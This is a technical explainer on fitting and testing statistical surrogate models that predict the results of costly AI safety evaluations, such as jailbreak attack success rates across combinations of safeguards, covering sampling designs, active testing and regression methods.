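# Surrogate models for expensive AI safety evaluations: fitting, testing and limits

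## What an evaluation surrogate is and what it predicts

An evaluation surrogate is a statistical model that predicts the result of an AI safety evaluation without running it. Evaluators run a limited number of real evaluations, fit the surrogate to those results, and use it to estimate the results of the evaluations they did not run. Engineers have long used surrogates for slow computer simulations. The method appeals to AI safety researchers because one full test of an AI system can take thousands of model runs, and a system with only eight optional safeguards has 256 possible versions.

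### How a safety evaluation works

A common test measures how often an attacker can get a language model to do something harmful. *HarmBench* (2024), a public benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, does this in three steps. First, an attack method turns each behaviour, such as writing a program that secretly records keystrokes, into prompts designed to get past the model's refusals. The model then answers every prompt. Finally, a judge, usually a second language model trained for the job, classifies whether each answer exhibits the behaviour or clearly attempts it, so a keystroke logger with a bug still counts. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack prompts that produce the harmful behaviour.

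Each prompt or task in an evaluation is an *item*. Other evaluations use this structure with different components. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an open-source framework with over 200 ready-made evaluations, lets users build evaluations from datasets, agents, tools and scorers.

Safety benchmarks judge answers in different ways. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran eight benchmarks on up to 192 language models. Some of the eight search the answer for set phrases, others use a trained classifier, and others use a language model as the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight judges on identical answers and found that a different judge, or a different cutoff for calling an answer harmful, could change the attack success rate. In one comparison, such a change affected which model looked more robust.

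### Where the cost arises

Some attack methods find their prompts by slow trial and error. *HarmBench* reports that one of them takes 20 minutes on a data-centre processor to find a single prompt against a fairly small model. At that speed, finding one prompt for each of the benchmark's 400 text behaviours takes about 133 processor-hours.

Testing a model on a single question costs little. Testing an agent, an AI system that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, costs more. *EarlyEval* (2026) points out that every step needs at least one model call and a task can run for dozens of steps. It puts the cost of one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, at several hundred dollars, and one pass over a related benchmark with images at more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. These benchmarks test coding skill, but safety tests of agents become expensive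 for the same reason.

The judge and any simulated user add to the cost of running the tested model. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents, uses all three. It runs 213 scenarios five times each, and 90 scenarios three times under each of three kinds of disturbance, which makes 1,875 conversations per model. Safety benchmarks reach larger totals because they have so many items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a full pass over modern suites takes on the order of 100,000 responses. Its data on 82 models include 467,000 responses for a single benchmark of 5,694 prompts.

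All of this gives the result for one *configuration* of each system. A configuration is the complete specification of what the evaluator tests: the model, its safeguards, its prompts and its settings. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) varied the conditions in which computer-using agents work, which gave over 8,000 configurations per scenario. It sampled these at random, with 20 runs for each of 387 scenarios, or 7,740 runs per model. Random sampling gives a sound average over all the configurations, but it doesn't estimate the result for a particular configuration outside the sample. A developer needs that estimate to decide which safeguards to ship.

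### The surrogate as an approximation of the pipeline

The *pipeline* is the full, expensive safety evaluation whose results the surrogate is meant to predict. A *query* is one real run of the pipeline and uses part of the budget.

In an invented example, an AI system has ten safeguards and settings, each either on or off, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. Testing every configuration on 500 attack prompts would take 512,000 runs. The budget covers 120 configurations, or 60,000 runs, about 12% of the total. The surrogate has to estimate the results for the other 904.

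A configuration in this invented system is a row of ten digits, x = (x₁, …, x₁₀), with a 1 for each component that is on and a 0 for each that is off. A query on x returns a measured attack success rate y:

y = f(x) + ε

Here f(x) is the rate the pipeline would give on average over many repetitions, and ε is the random error of a single measurement. Nobody has a formula for f, and the only way to learn about it is to pay for queries. The surrogate is a second function, f̂, that the evaluator can compute in an instant. Fitting it usually means choosing the f̂ that makes the average squared miss as small as possible over the M configurations in the fitting data:

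(1/M) Σ (yⱼ − f̂(xⱼ))²

*ShaplEIG* (2026) describes this step as ordinary supervised regression, with subsets of components as the inputs and their measured values as the outputs.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, applied the same set-up to a real safety problem. They wanted to know which of ten categories of jailbreak attack (methods of getting round a model's safety training) a developer should use to train a defence. Each query took a lot of work, because they had to build training data from a subset of attacks, retrain the model and test it on attacks they had kept back. Ten categories give 1,024 subsets, of which they measured 300. They fitted a surrogate to 150 of these, and its predictions for the other 150 were off by 0.066 on average, on a safety score from 0 to 1. That is accurate enough to tell strong subsets from weak ones, but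 not to rank two subsets whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

Part of any such error comes from the measurements. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and a judge can score the same answer differently. If a configuration in the invented example has a true attack success rate of 10%, and the 500 runs are independent, repeated measurements will have a standard deviation of up to √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or about 1.3 percentage points. Even a perfect surrogate would differ from the measured results by roughly that much, and this remaining error is called the *noise floor*.

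Repeating an evaluation averages out random error but doesn't correct a judge's systematic errors. In the experiments of *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the AI judge refused to score 240 of 8,003 responses. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence. A surrogate fitted to the understated figures would have reproduced the mistake, because it predicts the number the evaluation pipeline returns, not how safe the system is in the world.

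For the same reason, the pipeline has to stay fixed while the evaluator runs the queries. *HarmBench* found that changing the maximum length of the model's answers could alone change the attack success rate by up to 30%. An evaluator who changes the answer length or the judge halfway through is fitting one surrogate to two different functions. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) calls trust in a surrogate a "measured, perishable relationship" between a model, a task and a deployment, and says that retraining or data drift invalidates it.

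### Unrun items, untested models and untried combinations

The surrogate in the invented example predicts the results of untried combinations of safeguards. Researchers also use surrogates to predict a system's results on items it has not run, and the results of an AI model they have not fully tested. Each use needs its own kind of *subset evaluation*, a real evaluation that uses a chosen subset of the items or switches on a chosen subset of the system's components.

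The evaluator can predict unrun items by running the system on a small selection of a benchmark's items and estimating its score on the whole benchmark. This can work because items overlap, so a model that refuses one request for malware will probably refuse a similar one. The surrogate learns these regularities from *source models*, AI models whose full results are available for fitting, and uses them to predict the results of a *target model*. Both Fonseca Rivera's and Spagliardi's teams do this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each item's difficulty and each test-taker's ability.

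Sometimes the target model has run none of the benchmark's items. The surrogate must then use the model's results on other benchmarks, together with the source models' results on the one in question. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate task from predicting unrun items. It shows that the situation is common, since only 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs in one compilation of 133 benchmarks have a reported score. Prediction also appears to be harder in this case. On a suite of 18 tasks and 93 models, the best method's average error was 0.073 when the target model had answered eight items of each task, and 0.100 when it had answered none of the task in question. However, the two trials also differed in how much other data the method had.

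An average like that can hide large differences between models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing scores in the same way, found that the error varied about 40-fold across 84 models. Models newer than all the source models pose a separate difficulty.

To predict results for untried combinations of components, the evaluator varies the components and runs the whole set of items each time. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) gives the smallest example, with two updates to the software around a model. It tests neither update (00), the first alone (10), the second alone (01) and both together (11), with everything else held fixed. Testing both together is necessary because two changes that are harmless separately may be unsafe in combination, and testing one change at a time would not reveal this.

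Removing a single component can change the result. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a system with all its defences on leaked nothing in 5,000 attacks, while the same system without its output filter leaked 23 times. An evaluator can test all four configurations of a system with two components, but ten components give 1,024 configurations, so the evaluator has to predict some of the results. In *Agentic self-driving microscopy benchmarks support qualification but do not necessarily generalize* (2026), a laboratory automation study, researchers used a surrogate analysis of earlier tests to pick promising configurations of an AI agent that operates a microscope, and then tested those configurations.

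Data collected for one of these tasks are rarely useful for another. Full results for 120 configurations of one system are little help in predicting how a different AI model would behave with the same safeguards. In the invented example, testing one configuration on a thousand more items adds no information about the other 1,023.

### From wing design to AI testing

An engineer looking for the best wing shape has to simulate the airflow around many candidates, and one simulation can take hours or days. In the 1980s, statisticians began to treat such a simulator as an unknown function and fit a fast model to a sample of its runs. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) describes the usual method for building these surrogates, also called metamodels or emulators. A carefully designed set of runs of the full simulator is used to fit the emulator,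 which then replaces the simulator in tasks that need very many evaluations.

Training a machine learning model is expensive, so researchers use surrogates to predict how well a network will perform before training it. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* checked such predictions against exact answers, using 1,728 combinations of training settings, with a model trained for each, and a public collection of 15,625 network designs. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) describes surrogates for testing trained agents. These take the description of a simulated environment and predict the probability that an agent will fail in it, so that testers can focus their simulations on the environments where failure is most likely.

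An AI safety pipeline often returns slightly different results for the same configuration, so an evaluator may have good reason to spend part of the budget on measuring it twice. With many engineering simulators, a repeated run would waste money because they return the same answer every time.

### AI judges, smaller models and other stand-ins

An AI judge scores an answer that the system under test has produced, while a surrogate predicts the score for an answer that does not exist. Separating the two helps in tracing errors, because the judge can misread a real answer and the surrogate can then mispredict the judge's decision.

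A smaller AI model that an evaluator runs in place of a larger one differs from a surrogate because it produces real answers, though they are the answers of a different system. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) defines a surrogate as a fitted model that makes its predictions without calling the language model. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) instead uses "surrogate" for a cheaper, less faithful evaluation that researchers run alongside the full one. *EarlyEval* falls between these two definitions: it starts the agent on a real task, predicts the outcome from the first steps, and stops the run once the prediction is confident enough.

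### The vocabulary of testing a surrogate

An evaluator who has 120 results needs to hold some back from fitting to find out whether the surrogate works. The evaluator fits the surrogate to the *training set*, uses the *validation set* to choose between versions of it, and uses the *test set* once, at the end, to measure its error. *Leakage* occurs when information about the test results reaches the surrogate before that final measurement, for example because the evaluator measured one configuration twice and put one result in the training set and the other in the test set.

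*Interpolation* means predicting cases like those in the sample, and *extrapolation* means predicting cases outside its range. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) offers a check of interpolation that leaves out moments from the middle of a simulated reaction, and a check of extrapolation that cuts off the reaction's end. If all 120 queried configurations in the invented example had at least five components switched on, a prediction for a configuration with seven on would be interpolation, and a prediction for one with two on would be extrapolation.

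The direction of a surrogate's error matters as well as its size. A developer normally sets a safety limit, the highest attack success rate that a configuration may have. If the surrogate predicts too high a rate, the developer may reject a configuration that meets the limit or run an unnecessary query. If it predicts too low a rate, it may make a *false-safe error*, which means predicting that a configuration meets the limit when it doesn't. A surrogate with a small average error can still make false-safe errors, especially for configurations close to the limit, where an error of one percentage point can put the prediction on the wrong side of it.

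## Choosing which evaluations to run

The evaluator in the invented example can query 120 of the 1,024 configurations and has to choose the first of them before seeing any results. This choice limits what the surrogate can learn. For example, if two safeguards are only ever on together in the sample, fitting can't separate their effects. The evaluator also has to decide how many prompts to run on each configuration, and whether early results should guide later queries.

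### Four designs for on/off components

A *simple random* design gives every configuration the same chance of selection. With 120 queries, each component will be on in about 60, and each of the four on/off combinations of any two components will appear about 30 times. That is enough to estimate the effect of every component and the larger interactions between pairs. The average of the results is also an unbiased estimate of the average over all 1,024 configurations. However, the sample will include few configurations with almost every component on or almost every component off. Only 11 configurations have nine or ten components on, so the sample will contain about one of them, and a cautious developer may well want to ship a configuration with almost everything on.

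A *stratified* design divides the configurations into groups, called strata, and samples within each. The evaluator could group them by the number of components switched on, query all 22 configurations with zero, one, nine or ten on, and spread the other 98 queries over the remaining 1,002. The surrogate can then estimate what each component does alone and what happens when the developer removes it from the full system. Those 22 configurations make up 18% of the sample but only 2% of all configurations, so an estimate of the overall average has to weight each stratum's mean by the stratum's share of all configurations.

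A *space-filling* design keeps the tested configurations far apart, measuring distance as the number of components in which two configurations differ. With a random sample of 120, about a quarter of all configurations differ from every tested one in at least two components. A well-spread sample of the same size can reduce that number to a few dozen. Space-filling designs suit surrogates that predict from nearby results. However, the distance counts every component equally, so the design varies a setting that has no effect as thoroughly as the one that matters most.

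A *fractional factorial* design follows an algebraic rule that balances the components against each other. With three safeguards, a full test takes eight runs. A half-size version switches the third safeguard on exactly when the first two are in the same state, which gives 001, 100, 010 and 111. Each safeguard is on twice and off twice. However, the same sum gives both the third safeguard's effect and the interaction between the first two, so these four runs can't separate them. Statisticians call such effects *aliased*.

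For ten components, a 128-run design can estimate all ten single effects and all 45 pairwise interactions separately, and aliases them only with interactions among three or more components. A 64-run design still separates the single effects from the pairwise interactions but confounds some of those interactions with each other, so it is a poor choice when the concern is an unsafe pair. The invented budget covers eight configurations too few for the larger design, but cutting each query from 500 prompts to 468 makes all 128 fit.

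A factorial sample is hand-picked, so the evaluator has to draw the test set separately, at random.

 

### Breadth against precision

With m independent prompts and a true attack success rate of p, the standard error of a result is √(p(1 − p)/m), the formula behind the noise floor of 1.3 points for 500 prompts. At a true rate of 10%, the 60,000 runs in the invented budget could buy any of the following:

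| Prompts per configuration | Configurations | Standard error of each result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 120 | 1.3 points |
| 250 | 240 | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 600 | 3.0 points |
| 58 | 1,024 | 3.9 points |

The last row covers every configuration, and a surrogate would still be useful there for smoothing out the noise.

Noisy results are less of a handicap than they look, because the surrogate pools them. Suppose the evaluator tests n random configurations and the true rates vary between configurations with standard deviation τ. The variance of the estimated overall average is then roughly

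τ²/n + p(1 − p)/(nm)

Every row of the table has the same total number of runs, nm, so the second term is constant while the first shrinks as n grows. If τ is 4 points, the standard error of the average falls from about 0.39 points with 120 configurations to 0.20 with 600. The effect of a component is a difference between two averages, so its standard error also falls when the same number of runs is spread over more configurations.

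Precision matters when a decision depends on one configuration. Suppose the safety limit is 12% and the true rate is 10%. A test with 100 prompts will put the configuration over the limit about 20% of the time, and a test with 500 about 6%. Noisy results also make it hard to check the surrogate, since a 3-point noise floor hides the difference between a one-point error and a two-point error. Testing many configurations also takes a lot of compute when each one needs a fixed amount of setup, such as the retraining in Zhou and colleagues' study.

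A sensible compromise is to test many configurations roughly, then measure the most promising ones more precisely. In the invented example, testing 400 configurations on 100 prompts each would use 40,000 runs. The remaining 20,000 would cover the 20 most promising configurations on 1,000 prompts each, with a standard error of just under one point.

### Reusing prompts and repeating queries

Running the same prompts on every configuration makes comparisons between them more precise. Suppose two configurations have attack success rates of 10% and 8%. If each is tested on a different set of 500 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 percentage points. Now suppose both are tested on the same 500 prompts, of which 7% succeed against both, 3% only against the first and 1% only against the second. The standard error falls to 0.9 points, because the prompts that succeed against both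 cancel out.

Sharing prompts across configurations doesn't improve estimates of absolute rates in the same way. If the 500 prompts are easier than the attacks they represent, every measured rate will be too high, and testing more configurations won't reduce the error. A held-out test set won't reveal it either, because the test results come from the same prompts. If each configuration gets fresh prompts, these errors largely cancel across the sample. An evaluator who needs both comparisons and absolute rates can use a shared core of prompts and add a fresh batch for each configuration.

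Most of the budget is better spent on new configurations, which improve the surrogate more than repeats do, but repeats are useful in a few cases. Running about ten configurations twice gives a direct estimate of the noise floor, because half the average squared difference between the paired results estimates the variance of a single result. This variance includes randomness from the model and the judge, and also from the choice of prompts if the repeats use new ones. Rerunning one reference configuration every week or so can show whether the pipeline has drifted. A configuration close to the safety limit is also worth evaluating again before it ships.

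### Letting early results guide later queries

The designs so far fix the sample in advance. In *active selection*, the evaluator fits a surrogate to a first batch of results, uses its uncertainty to choose the next case to test, and refits. The surrogate must therefore give a margin of error with each prediction. A common choice is a *Gaussian process*, which treats the unknown results as jointly normal and uses their covariance to predict untested cases from tested ones. Its uncertainty grows with distance from the tested cases.

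The best next query depends on the purpose. To estimate an average, the evaluator should query a case that resembles many untested ones. To find out which configurations meet a 12% limit on the failure rate, it is more useful to query a configuration predicted at 12% give or take 3 points than one predicted at 5% give or take 1. To find failures, the evaluator should query cases where the predicted failure rate is high.

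All of these rules produce an unrepresentative sample. For example, if 100 prompts in a pool of 1,000 attack prompts succeed 55% of the time and the other 900 succeed 5% of the time, the true average success rate is 10%. An active rule that runs 50 prompts from each group would give an unweighted average of 30%. The evaluator can bring this back to 10% by weighting each result by the number of prompts it represents, which is 2 in the small group and 18 in the large one.

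Active selection usually changes the odds after every query, which calls for a more careful weight. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a formula called LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator. For a pool of N items and a budget of M, the result from step m gets the weight

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1)

and the estimate is the average of the weighted results. Here qₘ is the probability with which the rule picked that item from those remaining. Under uniform random selection qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1), the last bracket is zero, and every weight is 1. An item picked at twice the uniform rate gets a weight of about one half when the budget is small compared with the pool. If the evaluator runs the whole pool, all the weights return to 1, as they should.

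The formula works only if items are selected at random with known probabilities and every remaining item has some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring item gives the others no chance, so no weighting can correct its average.

### Active testing, from image classifiers to language models

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) used no weights in *Active Surrogate Estimators*. Their surrogate predicts the loss on every item in the pool, tested or not, and they average these predictions to get the estimate. The evaluator can therefore use any selection rule, including a deterministic one. Their rule favours items on which plausible versions of the surrogate disagree, especially those where the target model's loss is likely to be large.

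Kossen and colleagues tried the method on a classifier of handwritten digits that had never seen a seven in training, with a test pool of 60,000 digits that included sevens. The rule selected sevens first, then other digits once the loss on sevens had been measured. The estimates had a lower error than both LURE and random sampling. In a second experiment, on ordinary image classifiers, the surrogate beat LURE without using any test labels, because it had already learned enough from the training data. But when they did not refit the surrogate in the experiment with the missing sevens, both methods did poorly. The accuracy of an interpolated estimate depends on the surrogate, and they found that imperfect fitting accounted for almost all of the error.

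Repeatedly refitting the surrogate took too much compute for language models. Berrada and colleagues instead used a small language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and didn't update it afterwards. The surrogate only guides the selection, and LURE computes the estimate, so a crude surrogate makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. They evaluated Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text-classification tasks, with budgets of up to 400 labels. The median reduction in error across all settings was 32% relative to random sampling. The 7-billion-parameter model worked well as a surrogate for testing the 70-billion-parameter model.

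These savings are mostly in labels, but a safety evaluator usually wants to save model runs. In one of their experiments, which is closer to that problem, all the labels were already available and the small model chose which items to run on the large one. This beat random selection on three of the four datasets and roughly matched it on the other.

The method did badly in one setting, where the 70-billion-parameter model guided the testing on a set of film-review sentences. Of the 45 sentences with the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled, and removing the high-loss sentences solved the problem. An attack evaluation could go wrong in the same way if the selection rule kept choosing prompts that the judge scores incorrectly.

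Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error from a single run by resampling the weighted results many times and measuring how much the estimate varies. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true estimation error 88% of the time according to the paper's introduction, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels according to its detailed results. The method has no theoretical guarantee because the resampling treats the results as independent, which actively chosen results are not.

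### ProEval: starting from other models' results

A surrogate that starts from nothing wastes its first queries on learning which items are hard. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, start instead from the results of other models on the same benchmark. The system under test stays fixed, and the queries are individual items, each scored 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. (A later section covers other ways of choosing benchmark items adaptively.)

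To choose source models, the procedure clusters models by their item-by-item results on other benchmarks and keeps those in the target model's cluster. If the cluster has fewer than three models, it abstains. The share of source models that fail an item becomes the Gaussian process's starting prediction for that item, and the covariance between two items measures how strongly the source models tend to fail both or pass both. When the target fails one item, the predicted chance of failure rises for every item that has positive covariance with it.

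The estimate of the overall failure rate is the average prediction over all M items. This is *Bayesian quadrature*, which means estimating an average or integral from a probabilistic model of the function, with a variance attached. For each candidate item x, the method computes how much a query would reduce that variance:

[(1/M) Σⱼ kₜ(xⱼ, x)]² / (kₜ(x, x) + σ²)

Here kₜ is the covariance remaining after t queries and σ² is the noise variance. The evaluator next runs the item with the largest value, which tends to be one that covaries strongly with the rest of the benchmark. The formula doesn't contain the observed scores, so the evaluator can choose a whole batch in advance and run it in parallel.

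Huang and colleagues tested this with 16 models on nine datasets covering mathematics, reasoning, law and safety. On the four safety datasets, the models acted as graders and were scored on their agreement with human safety labels, not on their resistance to attacks. The baselines were random sampling and four versions of active testing with reweighted estimates. With a budget of 1% of each dataset, or 7 to 20 items, the errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from 0.2 to 6.7 percentage points, compared with 4.0 to 10.8 for random sampling. Each of the two LURE baselines did worse than random sampling on six of the nine datasets. This seems to conflict with the gains that Berrada and colleagues report, but they had budgets of hundreds of labels, and with a dozen items a single large weight can distort the estimate.

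The headline claim is that ProEval often gets within 1% of the true score with only 1 to 27 inputs. These figures are the smallest number of items at which the error was one percentage point or less. Finding that number requires the true score, which an evaluator in practice doesn't have, so they can't tell when to stop. The error can also rise again after reaching one point. With the full 1% budget, the errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash on three of the datasets were between 1.3 and 1.6 points. After one or two queries, nearly all the information in the estimate comes from the source models. The estimate will be accurate if the new model fails where similar models failed, but an evaluator looking for an unusually unsafe model can't assume that.

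The choice of source models therefore matters a great deal. In one test, a bad pair raised the error up to 100-fold. A broader trial of 78 model-benchmark combinations, with 20 queries each, gave a median error of 1.1 points and a mean of 2.7, which suggests that a minority of the errors were large. These figures exclude the 22% of cases in which the method abstained. For Gemma 3 12B on a set of school mathematics problems, the error at the 1% budget was 29.8 points, compared with 6.3 for random sampling. For Gemini 3 Flash on DICES, one of the safety datasets, it was 18.4, compared with 6.0. The paper's proof that the estimator is unbiased and its error bounded gives little assurance here, because it assumes far more source models than queries, and the experiments had at most 15 source models.

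The same Gaussian process can also search for failures. It keeps the items whose predicted score, plus a multiple of the uncertainty, reaches a failure threshold, and queries the most uncertain of them. On the mathematics problems, 30% of the items it chose were failures, compared with 7% of random ones. Huang and colleagues also gave likely failures to a language model as examples and asked it to write harder questions. One version rotated the topics to keep the questions varied. With topic rotation, 31.3% of the new mathematics questions produced failures, compared with 7.3% for a generator without guidance. On yes/no reasoning questions, the rate was 26.0% with topic rotation, 40.3% without it, and 30.3% for the unguided generator. The search experiments covered only mathematics and reasoning, so how well the search would find successful attacks is unknown. Its hit rate also doesn't measure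 how often a system fails in ordinary use, because the search picks or writes questions that are likely to cause failures.

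## Fitting a model that predicts untested configurations

After 120 queries, the evaluator in the invented example has to pick a family of formulas for the surrogate. Many formulas will fit the 120 results about equally well but predict different results for the other 904 configurations, so the predictions depend heavily on the choice of family.

### Turning a configuration into numbers

In the table of results used for fitting, an on/off component needs one column. A setting with several unordered options, such as a choice between three system prompts, needs a column for each option, because numbering the prompts 1, 2 and 3 would force a linear model's prediction for the second to fall halfway between its predictions for the other two. A numerical setting can go in as it is. Every input must be known before the query, so the number of refusals in a run can't be one.

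Some settings only apply when another component is on. A filter's threshold has no effect when the filter is off, and a zero in that column would look like a very low threshold. An extra column that records whether the setting applies removes the ambiguity. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. Its surrogate predicts the score out of 100 that a commercial platform gives an organisation's email security, based on 40 checks, many of which don't apply to every organisation. With only the outcomes of the checks, the average error on held-out organisations was 1.46 points. Adding columns for which checks applied, and some summaries of those columns, cut the error to 0.78 points.

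### Additive and interaction models

The simplest surrogate adds up one effect per component:

f̂(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₀x₁₀

Here β₀ is the predicted rate with everything off, and βᵢ is the change in that rate from switching component i on. The model has 11 coefficients and assumes that βᵢ is the same whatever else is on.

A pairwise model drops that assumption for two components at a time:

f̂(x) = β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

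The product xᵢxⱼ is 1 only when both components are on, so βᵢⱼ is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects. Ten components form 45 pairs, which brings the total to 56 coefficients. Including the 120 triples as well raises the total to 176.

With 120 results and 176 coefficients, infinitely many solutions fit every result exactly, including the noise. The pairwise model's 56 coefficients can be estimated, but fitting more coefficients makes predictions noisier. If each result has noise σ, an ordinary least-squares fit of p coefficients to n random results adds an error of roughly σ√(p/(n − p)) to a typical prediction. With the 1.3-point noise of the invented example, that is about 0.4 points for the additive model and 1.2 for the pairwise one. The pairs are therefore worth including only if leaving them out would add more than about a point of error.

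*Regularisation* makes larger models usable by adding a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The fit then minimises

(1/M) Σ (yⱼ − f̂(xⱼ))² + λ Σ |β|

where the second sum usually leaves out β₀. This version, the *lasso*, sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which suits a system in which only a few of the 45 pairs interact. *Ridge* regression penalises the squares instead and shrinks every coefficient without removing any. The evaluator chooses λ on validation data. With a suitable λ, even the 176-coefficient model can give sensible predictions from 120 results if most of the true effects are close to zero. But the penalty also shrinks real effects, and a modest interaction between two safeguards can disappear from the surrogate.

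Ordinary least squares gives the same predictions whether 1 means a component is "on" or "off", but the lasso generally doesn't, because its penalty depends on the coding. With 1 for "on", the pairwise model describes each component's effect in an otherwise bare system, and the penalty favours models that describe those effects simply. A developer who expects to ship a nearly full system can use 1 for "off" instead, so that the coefficients describe the effects of removing components from the full system.

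### Two filters that stop the same attacks

Suppose, in another invented example, that attacks succeed 40% of the time with no filter and 20% of the time with either of two filters alone. Nobody has tested both together. There are three common ways to combine the separate effects:

| Assumption | Calculation | Predicted rate with both filters |
|---|---|---|
| Effects add on the rate scale | 40 − 20 − 20 | 0% |
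| Effects multiply | 40 × ½ × ½ | 10% |
| Effects add on the log-odds scale | odds of 0.667 × 0.375 × 0.375 = 0.094 | 8.6% |

The odds are p/(1 − p). Each filter on its own cuts them from 0.667 to 0.25, which is the same as multiplying them by 0.375. Adding the filters' effects on the log odds is equivalent to multiplying these factors.

The true attack success rate with both filters depends on which attacks each one blocks. Out of 500 prompts, 200 succeed without a filter, and each filter blocks 100 of those. If both filters block the same 100, the rate with both is still 20%. If they block no prompts in common, the rate is zero. The multiplied figure of 10% is correct when the second filter blocks half of the attacks that the first one misses. With a safety limit of 12%, all three formulas predict that the pair is safe, which is a false-safe error if the filters overlap completely.

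Testing one filter at a time gives 40%, 20% and 20% in all these cases, so the evaluator also has to test the pair together, either directly or in a random sample. A random sample of 120 has about 30 configurations for each on/off combination of the two filters. If the rates within each group vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the estimated interaction is √(4 × 25/30), or about 1.8 points, so a 20-point interaction would be easy to detect. But if a third safeguard stops the same 100 attacks, the two filters add nothing in the half of the sample where that safeguard is on, and the average interaction falls to 10 points. Only a model with terms for triples can represent this difference.

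When every configuration is tested on the same prompts, the evaluator can estimate whether combining two filters will help without querying the pair, by comparing the prompts that got past each filter. If the two lists are nearly identical, the pair will probably do little better than either filter alone. This assumes that the filters don't affect each other and that the model behaves much the same way on a repeated prompt, so the comparison is better used to decide which pairs to query than to replace the query.

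For attack success rates, the log-odds scale is a good default because it keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. Fitting the model by logistic regression on the counts, such as 43 successes in 500 attempts, is better than converting each rate to log-odds first, which fails for a configuration with no successes because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The log-odds scale doesn't remove the need for interaction terms. In the two-filter example, the log-odds prediction without them is further from 20% than the prediction from simple multiplication.

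### Datamodels

*Datamodels*, by Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), largely introduced machine learning to the practice of fitting a linear surrogate to randomly sampled subsets. They wanted to predict how an image classifier's output on one picture depends on the pictures in its training data. For each query, they trained a network on a random half of a 50,000-image dataset and recorded its output on the target picture. The surrogate, fitted with a lasso penalty, has one on/off input for each training image and adds up the images' effects. They trained 300,000 networks and reused them for every target picture, just as an evaluator can fit a separate surrogate for each category of harm from one set of queries.

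On new random halves, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was above 0.99. This test was made easier by averaging the actual output over 100 networks trained on the same half, which removed most of the noise. The lasso penalty was essential. Without it, a surrogate fitted to all 300,000 networks did worse than a well-regularised one fitted to 10,000, even though the larger set had six results for every coefficient.

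Ilyas and colleagues also used the surrogate outside the range of its fitting data, to predict the effect of removing 10 to 1,280 chosen images from the full training set. Predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.96, and 0.90 on a second dataset. They then used the surrogate to choose images whose removal should make the classifier misclassify a target image. For more than 90% of 300 targets, a classifier retrained without the images chosen for it misclassified the target. Surrogates fitted to subsets of other sizes predicted some kinds of removal better and others worse, which supports sampling configurations close to the one the developer expects to ship.

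An additive model suits this case better than it would suit safeguards, because one image among 50,000 usually changes the result very little. One safeguard among ten can change it a lot and may largely duplicate another.

Later researchers have used the method in other settings. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) uses the same linear form to study how training data influence models of different sizes. (A later section covers whether the effects of safeguards carry over to another AI model.) *Datamodel-Based Data Selection for Nonlinear Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2025) uses an additive surrogate to choose which recorded data a controller uses. In its vehicle tests, the average rank correlation between predicted and true cost was 0.71 over 100 random subsets in each of ten driving contexts. The subset chosen with the surrogate was in the best 15% in eight contexts and the best 25%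 in all ten. These results show that the surrogate is useful for finding a good option, but a rank correlation doesn't show whether a configuration meets a fixed safety limit.

The closest use for safety behaviour is Zhou and colleagues' study of jailbreak categories, described earlier, which had ten inputs rather than 50,000.

### Gaussian processes, trees and neural networks

A Gaussian process, the method introduced earlier for active selection, needs no list of interactions. It assumes that similar configurations have similar results, and the evaluator chooses a formula, called a *kernel*, that defines "similar". A simple kernel for on/off components is

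k(x, x′) = s²ρᵈ

where d is the number of components in which the two configurations differ, s is the standard deviation of the true rates, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the similarity fades. Giving each component its own ρ allows the fit to discover that some settings hardly matter. The prediction for a new configuration x and its variance are

f̂(x) = μ + kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ)

s² − kᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k

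where μ is the assumed average rate, K holds the covariances between tested configurations, k holds their covariances with x, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the noise variance.

In the two-filter example, this assumption can produce an error much larger than the model's stated uncertainty. Take μ = 20%, s = 10 points and ρ = 0.8, and suppose the measured rates are 40% with no filter and 20% with either filter alone, with no noise. The formula gives each single-filter result a weight of 0.8 and the no-filter result a weight of −0.64, so the prediction for both filters is 20 − 0.64 × (40 − 20), or 7.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points. If the filters overlap completely, the true rate is 20%, more than three standard deviations above the prediction. With a fixed kernel, as in ProEval, the measured rates don't affect the uncertainty, so a surprising result increases it only if the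 evaluator re-estimates the kernel.

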